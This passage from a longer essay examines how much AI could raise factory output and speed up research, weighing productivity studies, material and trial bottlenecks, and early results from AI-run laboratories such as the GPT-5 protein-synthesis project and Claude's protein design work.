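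Even a comparison of factories with equal inputs can mislead. Statistics usually record the value of sales, so a factory with a famous brand may look efficient because it charges more. Prices don't explain all of the difference, since large productivity gaps remain in industries with nearly identical products after economists allow for prices. Productivity also suffers because labour and machines are in the wrong plants. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated in 2009 that allocating them between plants as in the United States would raise manufacturing productivity by 30 to 50% in China and 40 to 60% in India. An AI system that manages a single factory cannot make this change, because it requires expanding some factories and shrinking others.

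*What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American manufacturing plants with the Census Bureau and found that management practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, about as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. A fifth of the almost twofold productivity gap, measured on a log scale, is a gain of about 14%.

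An experiment in India found an effect of similar size. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms and compared them with plants that received less help. Better practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, through higher quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Because the plants were chosen at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey. The gain was still far smaller than a threefold increase, even though badly run plants are common in India.

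Neither result sets a limit for AI. The consultants taught a fairly standard set of practices, while an AI manager could watch every machine and delivery continuously. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. Many companies evidently fail to copy their own best practice from one plant to another, and an AI system that runs all of a company's sites might easily spread it. Still, human managers did not achieve the step from 17% to 200% in any of these studies, so it depends on what AI might do.

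Poor countries may have more to gain. A commenter on the note suggested setting up a company in India that would hire low-skilled workers cheaply and use AI training and direction to make them productive. He suspected that the gain across countries would exceed tenfold. Forethought agreed that its estimate suits the United States better and may be too low elsewhere. It added that weak institutions might limit output there however capable the workers were, and that it was unclear whether instruction alone could raise people to the level of the best workers.

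### How many people would change jobs?

Davidson and Hadshar's third gain comes from doubling the manual workforce. In a country with 60 office workers and 40 manual workers, 40 of the office workers would have to switch to manual work. If half of the 60 switched, manual labour would rise by 75%, and if a quarter did, by 37.5%.

Another commenter doubted that the workforce could double quickly. He expected many knowledge workers to choose unemployment benefits or a basic income over manual work. The possible gain is also smaller worldwide, because manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers. If a fifth of the world's workers had desk jobs and all of them switched to manual work, the manual workforce would grow by only 25%. High factory wages could attract subsistence farmers too, but someone would first have to build tractors to replace them.

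Someone who has just left an office job is unlikely to match an experienced fitter, though AI guidance might narrow the gap. A forecaster who assumes both that the workforce doubles and that every worker performs as well as the best is assuming that the newcomers will too.

### Do the gains multiply?

Gains can be multiplied only if they are independent, and the gain from better workers overlaps with the productivity gap between firms. The most productive firms tend to hire the most skilled people within each occupation, and these differences in staff statistically explain close to a fifth of the gap. Multiplying the two gains in full would therefore count part of the workers' contribution twice.

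Machines are a bigger problem. Economists often describe production with a formula such as

$$Y = A\,K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$$

Here *L* is the amount of labour, adjusted for workers' productivity, *K* is the machine time available and *A* is how well the firm uses both. With these illustrative exponents, 10% more labour raises output by about 6% if machine time stays the same. Output rises in proportion to *A*, but doubling both the number of workers and their productivity quadruples *L* and raises output only 2.3-fold with the same machine time.

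The next table applies this formula under different assumptions. All the rows assume the manual workforce doubles. The bottom row uses the 17% gain from the Indian trial and the 1.4-fold gain from the warehouse.

| Assumptions | Same machine time | Machine time doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's factors: firms 3, workers 2 | 6.9 times | 9.1 times |
| Firms 1.7, workers 2 | 3.9 times | 5.2 times |
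| Firms 1.17, workers 1.4 | 2.2 times | 2.9 times |

Output reaches the full 12 only if machine time also quadruples. The disagreement about a tenfold gain is therefore partly about how many machines now stand idle, and the rest is mainly about management. The bottom row is closest to what researchers have measured among people, while the top row assumes that AI runs firms far better than the consultants did.

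Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious with their own factors when they estimate how fast robots could multiply. They consider the same gains of 2 from workers and 3 from firms, but write in a footnote that a sixfold speed-up "seems aggressive given the difficulty of quickly making new factories", and use a factor of 2 to 4 instead.

### A pump plant and a refinery

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 pumps a week with a single 40-hour-a-week shift. Most of the work is assembly at benches, so the workers set the pace. AI guidance makes them 1.4 times as fast, and better scheduling and fewer faults raise output by another 17%. The company also doubles its workforce to run a second shift at the same benches. Weekly output rises to 1,000 × 1.4 × 1.17 × 2, or nearly 3,300 pumps.

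An oil refinery already runs day and night. Its output depends on the size of its vessels and pipes, so adding a second set of operators would not increase it. Suppose that breakdowns and maintenance stop the refinery for 8% of the year. If AI halves the lost time and improves the yield by 3%, output rises by about 7%.

| Source of the gain | Pump plant | Refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Faster workers | 1.4 times | none |
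| Better organisation | 1.17 times | 1.07 times |
| Twice as many workers | 2 times | none |
| Total | 3.3 times | 1.07 times |

An economy has plants of both kinds, and they depend on each other. If the two kinds of output have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, total output rises only about 1.6-fold. The pump plant could not use its full gain because it would run short of metal and fuel.

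A commenter raised this objection using examples from industry. Primary metals and chemical plants typically run around the clock, as do most mines. He estimated that light manufacturing runs for about 100 of the week's 168 hours, but he took that figure from an AI model, so it deserves little trust. If it is right, longer hours could raise output there by at most about 70%. When Forethought compares a robot with a human worker, it counts a threefold gain from working day and night separately from the robot's higher productivity. But extra shifts for people require extra workers, so the gains from adding shifts and adding workers are largely the same.

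### Materials

The pump plant needs 3.3 times as many castings if the pump's design stays the same, and the foundry may not be able to supply them. The plant could redesign the pump to use less metal, but a new design may need new tools.

A country can also change what it makes. The commenter who raised the point about shifts thought a tenfold rise in today's products was infeasible, but he thought the value of output could rise tenfold if factories switched to goods worth much more per tonne. He suggested building robots to drive existing cars instead of building new self-driving cars, since a robot needs far less material. On this view, steel tonnage would hardly change, so the country could not build ten times as many bridges, and he expected construction to suffer as steel went to robots.

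Mining more ore takes years. Another critic of the note cited average times of more than a decade from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and the start of production. Even a deposit that geologists have already studied therefore takes more than four years, on average, to reach production. Forethought replied that companies can open many mines at once, so the number of mines could rise eightfold in three years even if each takes three years to build. It also asked how much of the delay was due to bureaucracy, and how much faster the work would go if people and robots worked day and night with ten times the budget.

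The reply is right about the long run, because slow construction does not limit how many mines a country can start. But it does delay the first additional ore, and a gain expected within a few years could be largely over before the new mines open. Until then, higher output would depend on stocks, recycling, spare capacity and designs that use less material.

### Skill that needs practice

Another critic questioned whether AI could direct manual workers at all. He argued that people need muscle memory to become good at a physical task, and that they would struggle to build it if AI kept changing the process. He would rather have AI adapt old commercial machinery and drones, then train software in simulation to run them.

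Existing machines could take over some tasks, but they are scarce, as Shulman points out, and converting them also takes parts and skilled labour. His point about practice is harder to answer. A novice with goggles can set a spinning wafer to the right speed because the difficulty lies in knowing the setting, but nobody learns to lay an even weld from a description alone. Live correction may make practice more efficient, but the learner still has to spend hours practising.

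AI could reduce the skill each worker needs. It might split a job into short tasks, so that a newcomer repeats one movement all day and an experienced welder only welds. This works best in long production runs. It suits repair work less, because repairs vary from one job to the next, but repair workers often spend more time finding the fault than fixing it, and AI could help a great deal with finding it.

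An AI system also has to learn thousands of undocumented details from the people who know them before it can direct anyone else, so the first months in an old factory may bring little gain. A commenter writing from an engineering perspective gave the example of a machine whose operator has to tighten a certain screw before use, a step that no manual mentions. He thought it might be easier to build a new automated industry in a special zone than to patch the existing one, but a new industry would give up the main advantage of AI-directed labour, which is that it needs no new factories.

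### Why workers might not go along with it

Skilled workers have reasons to withhold those details. Forethought notes that AI direction could make workers more interchangeable and narrow the differences in their pay. An experienced fitter who wears a camera may be helping to train a cheaper replacement. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that raising productivity might mean sacrificing freedom and other things that people value.

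People also respond to how they are measured. The British warehouse paid bonuses for output above a threshold, and its managers worried that workers were trying to influence which goods the truck drivers brought them, since getting easy products was the easiest way to a good score. An AI supervisor that judged people by speed would face the same behaviour unless it allowed for the difficulty of each task.

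Companies can also use pay to win workers' cooperation. A Danish maker of construction machines introduced group performance pay at one of two almost identical factories, and performance there rose by 19%. That is slightly more than Bloom's consultants achieved in India, and it required no new technology. Workers may tolerate more AI direction if they receive a share of the gain, though each company would have to negotiate the terms.

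Laws slow adoption in some countries. German works councils, which represent employees within a company, have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. The European Union's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they assign tasks based on individual behaviour or monitor performance. Governments might add taxes or restrictions to protect jobs. Some companies will also refuse to send video of their production lines to an outside AI provider because it would reveal trade secrets. They could run the AI on their own computers instead, but that costs more.

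Safety limits how fast people can do physical work. A person who unpacks boxes twice as fast also lifts twice the weight in a day. The average worker in Sheveleva and colleagues' records spent only 87 hours on the measured task in 230 days, so the fastest workers' speeds do not show what most people could sustain through full shifts for years. AI can reduce some dangers, for example by stopping a worker from opening a pressurised line. But a plant that doubles its staff with beginners while speeding up the work creates other dangers, so a careful employer would make these changes one at a time.

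## How much of research and development has to wait for physical experiments?

A team developing a drug, an aircraft or a new alloy usually goes through seven steps. AI can shorten some of them far more than others.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Reading earlier work, comparing ideas | Little, if the data exist |
| Design | Nearly all of it | Little |
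| Simulation | Writing the model | Computing, and measurements to check the model against |
| Building | Instructions, orders, schedules | Making parts, growing cells |
| Testing | Choosing the tests | The tests themselves |
| Analysis | Nearly all of it | Little |
| Approval | Preparing the documents | The regulator's review |

When a test fails, the team has to revise the design and test again, so the total time depends on how long each round takes and how many rounds there are. AI can do little about how fast a cell divides or a metal part wears out, but it may be able to reduce the number of rounds.

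It is hard to say how much of a researcher's time goes on steps that AI could shorten. Managers at Anthropic and at the Allen Institute, a bioscience research centre, describe analysis, annotation and coordination as bottlenecks that can stretch research into years in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). Both organisations have a stake in AI agents that do this work.

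Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give a less favourable picture in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that six require only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. But their test is strict, since it excludes planning and directing studies, much of which a person could do at a computer. Only about half of the eight excluded tasks, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, clearly need someone in the laboratory. An AI that could do all remote work would therefore cover more of the job than their count suggests.

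### What sets the pace in each field

| Field | What mainly sets the pace | Time for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | Thinking and checking | Milliseconds for some proofs |
| Aircraft | Prototypes and safety certification | Thousands of hours for a new design |
| Chemistry and cell biology | Reactions and cell growth | Up to days or weeks |
| Animal research | The animals' biology | Months or more |
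| Clinical trials | Finding patients and waiting for outcomes | Nearly 7.5 years on average |
| Particle physics and fusion | Building the machine | No full-scale results until it is finished |

The figure for clinical trials comes from an OpenAI policy document and probably refers to the whole series of trials for one drug. The entries for mathematics and aircraft come from *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, a blog post in which the turbulence researcher Duraisamy applies Amdahl's law to whole fields. He guesses that thinking and routine work make up 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which would limit the speed-up to about 10 times. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which would limit it to about 1.4 times.

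The aviation figure is probably too low for development alone, because Duraisamy's list of obstacles includes retraining pilots and replacing existing fleets, which delay the use of a new aircraft rather than its invention. Engineers also know the equations for airflow and for electrical circuits, so simulation can already replace some wind-tunnel tests and some trial chips. A chip designer can check a circuit in software, but engineers still have to test a new manufacturing process on real wafers.

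Materials research probably has to wait for physical experiments more than mathematics does and less than medicine does. An AI system could propose a compound within hours, but someone then has to make and measure it. However, the samples are often small, so a laboratory can make many at once.

Biology is harder because simulation often fails. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the example of inserting a gene from a small plant into a common gut bacterium. Biologists often cannot predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein, so they have to try it and wait for the culture to grow.

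Research in some fields has to wait for large facilities to be built. Particle physicists already have more theories than their data can decide between, so even a superintelligent physicist might not help much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Fusion researchers can simulate a plasma, but they cannot test a full-sized reactor until someone builds one.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

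The particle physics example comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposes thinking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Research may likewise gain little from more intelligence when something else is scarce.

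Amodei lists five things that could be scarce or fixed: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of complex systems, what laws and habits allow, and what physics allows. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, it might develop cell cultures that answer questions that now require live animals.

He estimates that in biology, where he used to work, about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

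Amodei's main evidence is that a shortage of ideas, rather than of experiments, seems to have limited discovery. A few people make many of these discoveries, often with small budgets. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. These examples are suggestive, but Amodei chose them with hindsight. In the 1980s nobody knew which of many bacterial oddities would prove useful, and biologists spent some of those 25 years doing laboratory work to find out what CRISPR does.

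Amodei stops at roughly a tenfold speedup because experiments have a fixed delay, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. If a discovery takes four rounds of six months each, it takes at least two years, but 50 teams could pursue 50 separate discoveries in that time. He is therefore open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

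Amodei has largely kept to this position. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he repeated that the physical world's response time might limit powerful AI. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, he said in July that AI was not yet producing ten years of science a year. He blamed the AI itself, researchers' ability to use it and the surrounding infrastructure. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that he then repeated the tenfold forecast and expected early signs of progress within months. Anthropic sells AI to biologists, so his optimism coincides with his company's interests.

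Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, a thousand times the growth required.

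That margin is less safe than it looks, because multiplying by ten assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, another thousandfold increase in it would barely help unless the number of experiments also grew. The forecast therefore depends on the reasons given for expecting experiments to matter less.

One reason is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not determine the overall rate. Suppose half of technology speeds up 20-fold and the other half only 1.4-fold. The average speed-up is 10.7-fold, just enough to make a century of progress in a decade. But if each advance needed equal amounts of work from both halves, one after the other, the speed-up would be only 2.6-fold.

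MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of the last century's inventions includes penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and high-yield crops, all of which needed laboratories, test flights or field trials. A decade with a hundred years' progress in mathematics but ordinary progress in medicine and engineering might match the average progress of a decade in which fields advanced more evenly, but people would find it much less transformative.

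They also argue that AI would have advantages no human researcher has, because it could know many sciences at once and spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem. These advantages matter for physical research mainly if they lead to better experiments.

### How to need fewer experiments

Suppose one of 64 batches of an ingredient is contaminated, and a test takes a week. Testing the batches one at a time could take 63 weeks. A technician could instead mix samples from half the batches and test the mixture to learn which half contains the contaminated batch, then repeat the process on that half. This will find the batch in six weeks.

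She can do better by numbering the batches from 0 to 63 as six-digit binary numbers. She prepares six mixtures, one for each digit, and adds a batch to a mixture if its number has a 1 in that position. She then tests all six mixtures at once. After one week, she writes a 1 for each mixture that fails and a 0 for each that passes, which gives the number of the bad batch.

In this example, good planning cuts 63 tests to 6 and 63 weeks to one, but it can't produce an answer in a day. The plan also works only if testing a mixture reliably reveals one bad batch. Biologists often can't count on that, because substances in a mixture may interact.

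AI could look for plans like this in every laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that when experiments are scarce, it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful ones and analysing their results. Researchers could record far more from each test, and AI could search old data for answers that nobody looked for at the time.

Simulation removes the need for some tests, but the successes so far required a great deal of measurement first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, replaced work that could take a whole doctorate. Duraisamy guesses that AlphaFold's training data took about 100,000 doctoral years to gather. AI weather forecasts similarly build on more than 50 years of work on simulators and methods for using sensor data.

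Early success can also make a problem look closer to solved than it is. *Will AI solve medicine?*, by Dattani and Trefethen, discusses a biologist's list of protein design problems that papers from 2003 to 2009 made look solved. Researchers are still working on all of them, and existing methods often do poorly on the proteins researchers want to study. The first proteins modelled were often the easy ones, with the most data. A simulated cell that could replace living cells in experiments might speed up biology enormously, but biologists would first need to do many more experiments on real cells.

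Running independent tests in parallel works today, without any better theory, though it needs more equipment and more hands.

### The case for small gains

Erdil and Barnett doubt that faster research would be the main way AI changes the economy. American output per hour worked grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that private and public R&D contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

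On these figures, making R&D ten times as fast would raise its contribution to annual growth from 0.4 percentage points to 4, and total growth to about 5.5%, provided companies adopted inventions as readily as they do now. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating R&D would add at least a few points, but they expect automating ordinary work to add more, because the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour.

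The estimate of a fifth may be too low. When an office buys computers, the statistics count much of the gain as extra equipment, even though it depended on the invention of the computer. A small share of economic growth also doesn't mean that research itself must stay slow. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would matter to patients far more than its effect on output per hour suggests.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory machines have already automated parts of a scientist's job without dramatically speeding up research, which suggests that the remaining parts limit the overall pace. But the AI that Amodei's essay describes would choose the experiments, direct the people who carry them out and invent new methods, rather than just analyze data better. Earlier tools did none of this, so their modest effect is weak evidence about the effect of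 an AI that can.

Erdil and Barnett answer that an AI with such broad abilities could also do most other jobs. Science would then speed up mainly because AI had automated the work around it, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect people, and later robots, to move into running experiments. Both accounts treat physical capacity as important, but they differ on how much faster research could go before that capacity grows.

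Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* focuses on experimental throughput (the number of experiments researchers can run in a given time) as the most likely limit in chip research, robotics and biomedicine.

Inference Magazine's most detailed case is AI research, where experiments run on computers. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme perhaps five times as fast. AI systems doing research would run on the same chips as the experiments, so each one would leave less computing power for testing ideas. The magazine concludes that a company should not run any of these systems unless their ideas are better than those of its best people.

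That conclusion now looks too strong. OpenAI's heavy use of agents in its own research suggests that the company thinks they are worth the computing power, even though the agents' original ideas are still weak. The point about competing uses also doesn't apply to biology or aircraft, since an AI that designs a wing doesn't use up wind tunnel time. In those fields, the worry is testing capacity. A laboratory that can test ten designs a month gains little from having a thousand good ones, beyond being able to choose the ten most promising.

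Even this more sceptical analysis, from Inference Magazine, forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9% a year to economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end.

### A ten-year drug programme

According to BOL News' *AI Revolution to Fight Cancer & Alzheimer's*, developing a drug and getting it approved usually takes 10 to 12 years. If a programme takes ten years and its clinical trials take 7.5 years, the average given by OpenAI, 2.5 years remain for discovery, laboratory and animal tests, and the regulator's decision. The division between thinking and other work in the next table is an assumption.

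| Stage | Total | Thinking and paperwork | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, laboratory and animal tests, approval | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Clinical trials | 7.5 years | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| Whole programme | 10 years | 3 years | 7 years |

If the thinking took no time, the programme would still last seven years, a speed-up of 1.4 times. BOL News also reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested AI could cut the ten years to a few weeks. That might be possible for designing the molecule, but not for a programme that includes trials like today's.

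Choosing better drug candidates could help more. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), estimates that about 10% of drugs entering trials succeed, which means nine failures for every success on average. Halving the failures to 4.5 would raise the success rate to 18%. The successful drug would still take seven years, but a company that tried one candidate after another would reach it much sooner. The last column below assumes that a failed candidate takes five years today, or 3.5 if thinking took no time.

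| | Years for the successful drug | Candidates per success | Years if tried one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 | 55 |
| No thinking time | 7 | 10 | 38.5 |
| No thinking time, half the failures | 7 | 5.5 | about 23 |

The total falls by more than half, and fewer failures save almost as much time as instant thinking. A company could also test ten candidates at once instead of waiting for each one to fail before trying the next. If their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 65% of the time today, and 87% of the time with half the failures. But the company would have to pay for ten sets of trials and find patients for all of them.

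AI might halve failures in drug development, but this is still a hypothesis. According to BOL News, the chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals said that his company had used 50 AI systems to evaluate 10,000 compounds and that none of the systems had produced an effective medicine by itself.

The six years of waiting in trials matter most, and Amodei thinks they could shrink dramatically. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. Amodei thinks trials of drugs that work very well could realistically take about a year from start to finish. If the six years fell to one and thinking took no time, the whole programme would take two years, five times as fast as today.

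Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, objects that Amodei confuses how often trials succeed with how long they take. She quotes him as predicting one-year trials in a 2026 interview, but in the transcript the interviewer, Patel, supposes the one-year figure, and Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Her objection still applies because his essay does give the one-year figure.

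Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Rat experiments predict unusually well which drugs will work, and 84% of its large final trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet those trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development, though cheap existing treatments may also put investors off. The example shows that good predictions alone don't make a trial short.

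Amodei is right that drugs with strong effects can be tested in smaller and shorter trials. Suppose 2% of patients break a bone each year, and a trial gives 1,000 people the drug and 1,000 a placebo. If the drug prevents a third of fractures, about 13 people on the drug and 20 on the placebo will have broken a bone after a year, a gap that could easily be chance. If it prevents nearly all of them, the numbers will be about 1 and 20, and the benefit will be obvious. But short trials don't reveal side effects that take years to appear, and it may take decades to show that a drug against ageing works.

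Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome, such as bone density for fractures. AI may help find these signs, but regulators have to accept them, which took 12 years for bone density. Teslo also points to Australia, where researchers need an ethics committee's approval for most early trials but only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that patients there get their first dose in about half the time as in the United States. Amodei also wants faster approval, because he expects AI to find more drugs than the current system can process.

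## What have AI-run laboratories and AI-guided experimenters achieved so far?

Drug programmes take years, so nobody can yet measure how today's AI affects a whole one. Smaller experiments give earlier evidence, some of it from *self-driving laboratories*, in which software chooses experiments and machines carry out most of them.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

Suppose a company wants a stronger glue and can vary the amounts of six ingredients. Software proposes a few hundred mixtures, and a checking program rejects any that the lab's robots can't make. The robots prepare the rest and measure how well each one sticks. The software uses the results to predict the strength of untested mixtures. For the next batch, it selects some mixtures that it predicts will be strong and others whose strength it can't predict well, because testing those improves its predictions the most. The cycle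 repeats until the glue stops improving or the budget runs out.

People still prepare and load the materials, repair the machines and decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a blocked nozzle.

AI-run laboratories are older than today's chatbots. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) names Adam as the first published example of a closed-loop system that designed and ran experiments to test hypotheses. It also lists later laboratories for thin films, adhesives and battery electrolytes. Language models can do things the software in my glue example wouldn't need to do, such as read papers, suggest an ingredient that nobody had put on the list and explain the choice in writing. They also make new kinds of mistakes. *GPT-Lab* (2023) used a GPT model to plan experiments for a chemistry robot. The model was often wrong, so its developers had to add automatic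 checks and retries, which made it much more expensive to use.

A self-driving laboratory might run more experiments, make each experiment cheaper or reach a useful answer sooner. Only the last of these counts as an R&D speed-up, and the first two don't guarantee it. If the glue company tests 1,000 mixtures a day instead of 10, but most of the extra ones are minor variations on a bad recipe, it may not find a good glue any sooner.

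In *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), AI agents tuned a method of building DNA strands one letter at a time until the average yield per step reached 97.7% on an eight-letter sequence. At that rate, about 83% of strands would be complete after eight letters, but only about 10% after a hundred. We can't tell from the yield how long human chemists would have needed to match it.

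### A cheaper way to make protein

The most thoroughly documented recent case connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the system improved cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid extracted from cells instead of in living cells. The goal was to lower the cost of a standard fluorescent test protein, compared with the best recipe another research group had published.

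| | Earlier recipe | Cheapest new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.0 g |
| Cost per litre of mixture | $1,676 | about $1,280 |

The system tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds, and the whole project tested about 36,000 in six months. Each test used a fiftieth of a millilitre, so at these prices the ingredients cost about three cents per test, not counting plates, machines or staff.

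This is clear evidence of many experiments and a cheaper product, but weaker evidence of faster discovery, because nobody gave human scientists the same machines for the same six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) claims that such laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. Even if that is right, it compares robots with manual work, and a good human scientist could also use the robots.

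It is also unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The laboratory's standard set-up fixed both at lower amounts than in that recipe, and GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. A calculation from the published figures attributes about 80% of the saving per litre to using less extract and DNA. GPT-5's main contribution was therefore to find mixtures that still produced plenty of protein with less of these expensive ingredients.

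Halfway through the project, people also improved the cell extract, changed the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing the earlier recipe. Performance jumped in the next round, but because all these changes were made together, it is impossible to tell how much each one mattered. The comparison with the earlier recipe has a similar weakness, because it relies on the yield published by another group, which used its own extract.

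Besides loading and unloading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that the machines followed, checked by hand which solutions the equipment could dispense accurately, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. People also ran tests by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. The cheapest recipe made 3.0 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the shallow plates that the robots used, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. A laboratory that searches for recipes in one kind of container can therefore miss the best recipe for another, so somebody has to check for this.

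Only two of GPT-5's 480 plate designs had fundamental flaws. In one, the test wells contained only sugars because GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly. But this low error rate covers only designs that had already passed an automatic check. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

The project could probably have gone faster. It took six months, with about four spent on the first three rounds and two on the last three. Each batch usually reacted for about 20 hours, so six rounds needed only about five days of reaction time if the machines could run every plate in a round together. Much of the delay probably came from limited machine time, preparation and fixing problems, which more equipment and practice could reduce without making the reactions any faster.

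The recipes may not work well for other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best on twelve others, and a standard test showed clearly visible amounts of only six. A more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that it demonstrated the gains on one protein in one system, with human oversight, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. OpenAI sells the model and Ginkgo sells the automation, so it would be valuable for a laboratory with no stake in either to repeat the work.

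### Designs that fail less often

AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed by proposing better candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the company asked its Claude models to design small proteins that stick to target proteins, an early step in developing some drugs. Claude ran existing specialist design software for 24 or 48 hours with no further scientific guidance. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the designs.

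Of 1,320 designs, 354 stuck to their targets, and Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was highest, at 35%, when the model worked on one target at a time. Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as typical for the field. At 12.5%, the middle of that range, a team has to make and test eight designs for each success, compared with about three at 35%.

The outside tests are stronger evidence than a company's own measurements would be, but the comparison with the typical success rate is still loose. That rate comes from a public database covering other targets, and many of Anthropic's targets were standard ones with plenty of published research. Success also varied widely between targets. On a protein from a public design contest, 40% of one model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the entrants' designs. On another protein, none of the 90 designs worked.

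Laboratory testing still takes weeks. If a specialist needs three weeks for design and testing takes another three, cutting design to two days makes the whole cycle about 1.8 times as fast. The higher success rate could save more time if it means the team avoids a second round. But a protein that sticks to its target is still far from being a drug, and Anthropic notes that such proteins are not a standard type of medicine.

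Anthropic's other test used a single chemical sample. A Claude model analysed the raw files from two instruments within 23 minutes. It put the sample's purity at 96.4%, while the contract laboratory that had measured the sample put it at 96.33%. The time saved depends on the comparison. Anthropic says a chemist usually needs 30 to 60 minutes. According to the laboratory's own records, hands-on processing took only about two minutes for each file of one type, but its report arrived four days after the first measurement. Some of that time was spent on a follow-up measurement, and some on waiting for a chemist to get to the sample. An AI that is always available could remove much of the waiting even if it analysed the data no faster than a person.

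Understanding a result can also take longer than producing it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), researchers working on immune-cell therapies gave GPT-5 Pro data from experiments they had already done. They judged that the model would have given them the likely biological explanation within minutes, and wrote that it identified things they had missed. This is promising, but the researchers could recognise a good explanation because they had already done the work. A team without that knowledge would still have to test the model's suggestion.

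### A disputed discovery

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), announced in September 2026, describes a more ambitious result. It came from a search for unusual enzymes in public DNA databases, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 enzymes of one type in 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. The enzyme was already known, but the arrangement around it appeared to be new.

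Anthropic said that choosing the 20 candidates would have taken an expert weeks or months. The agents worked for nearly 20,000 hours in total, about ten working years for one person, so the search was quick mainly because so many of them worked at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people then did all the laboratory work. Early experiments suggested that the system might be programmable, like CRISPR, but its function was still unknown. The results had not been peer reviewed.

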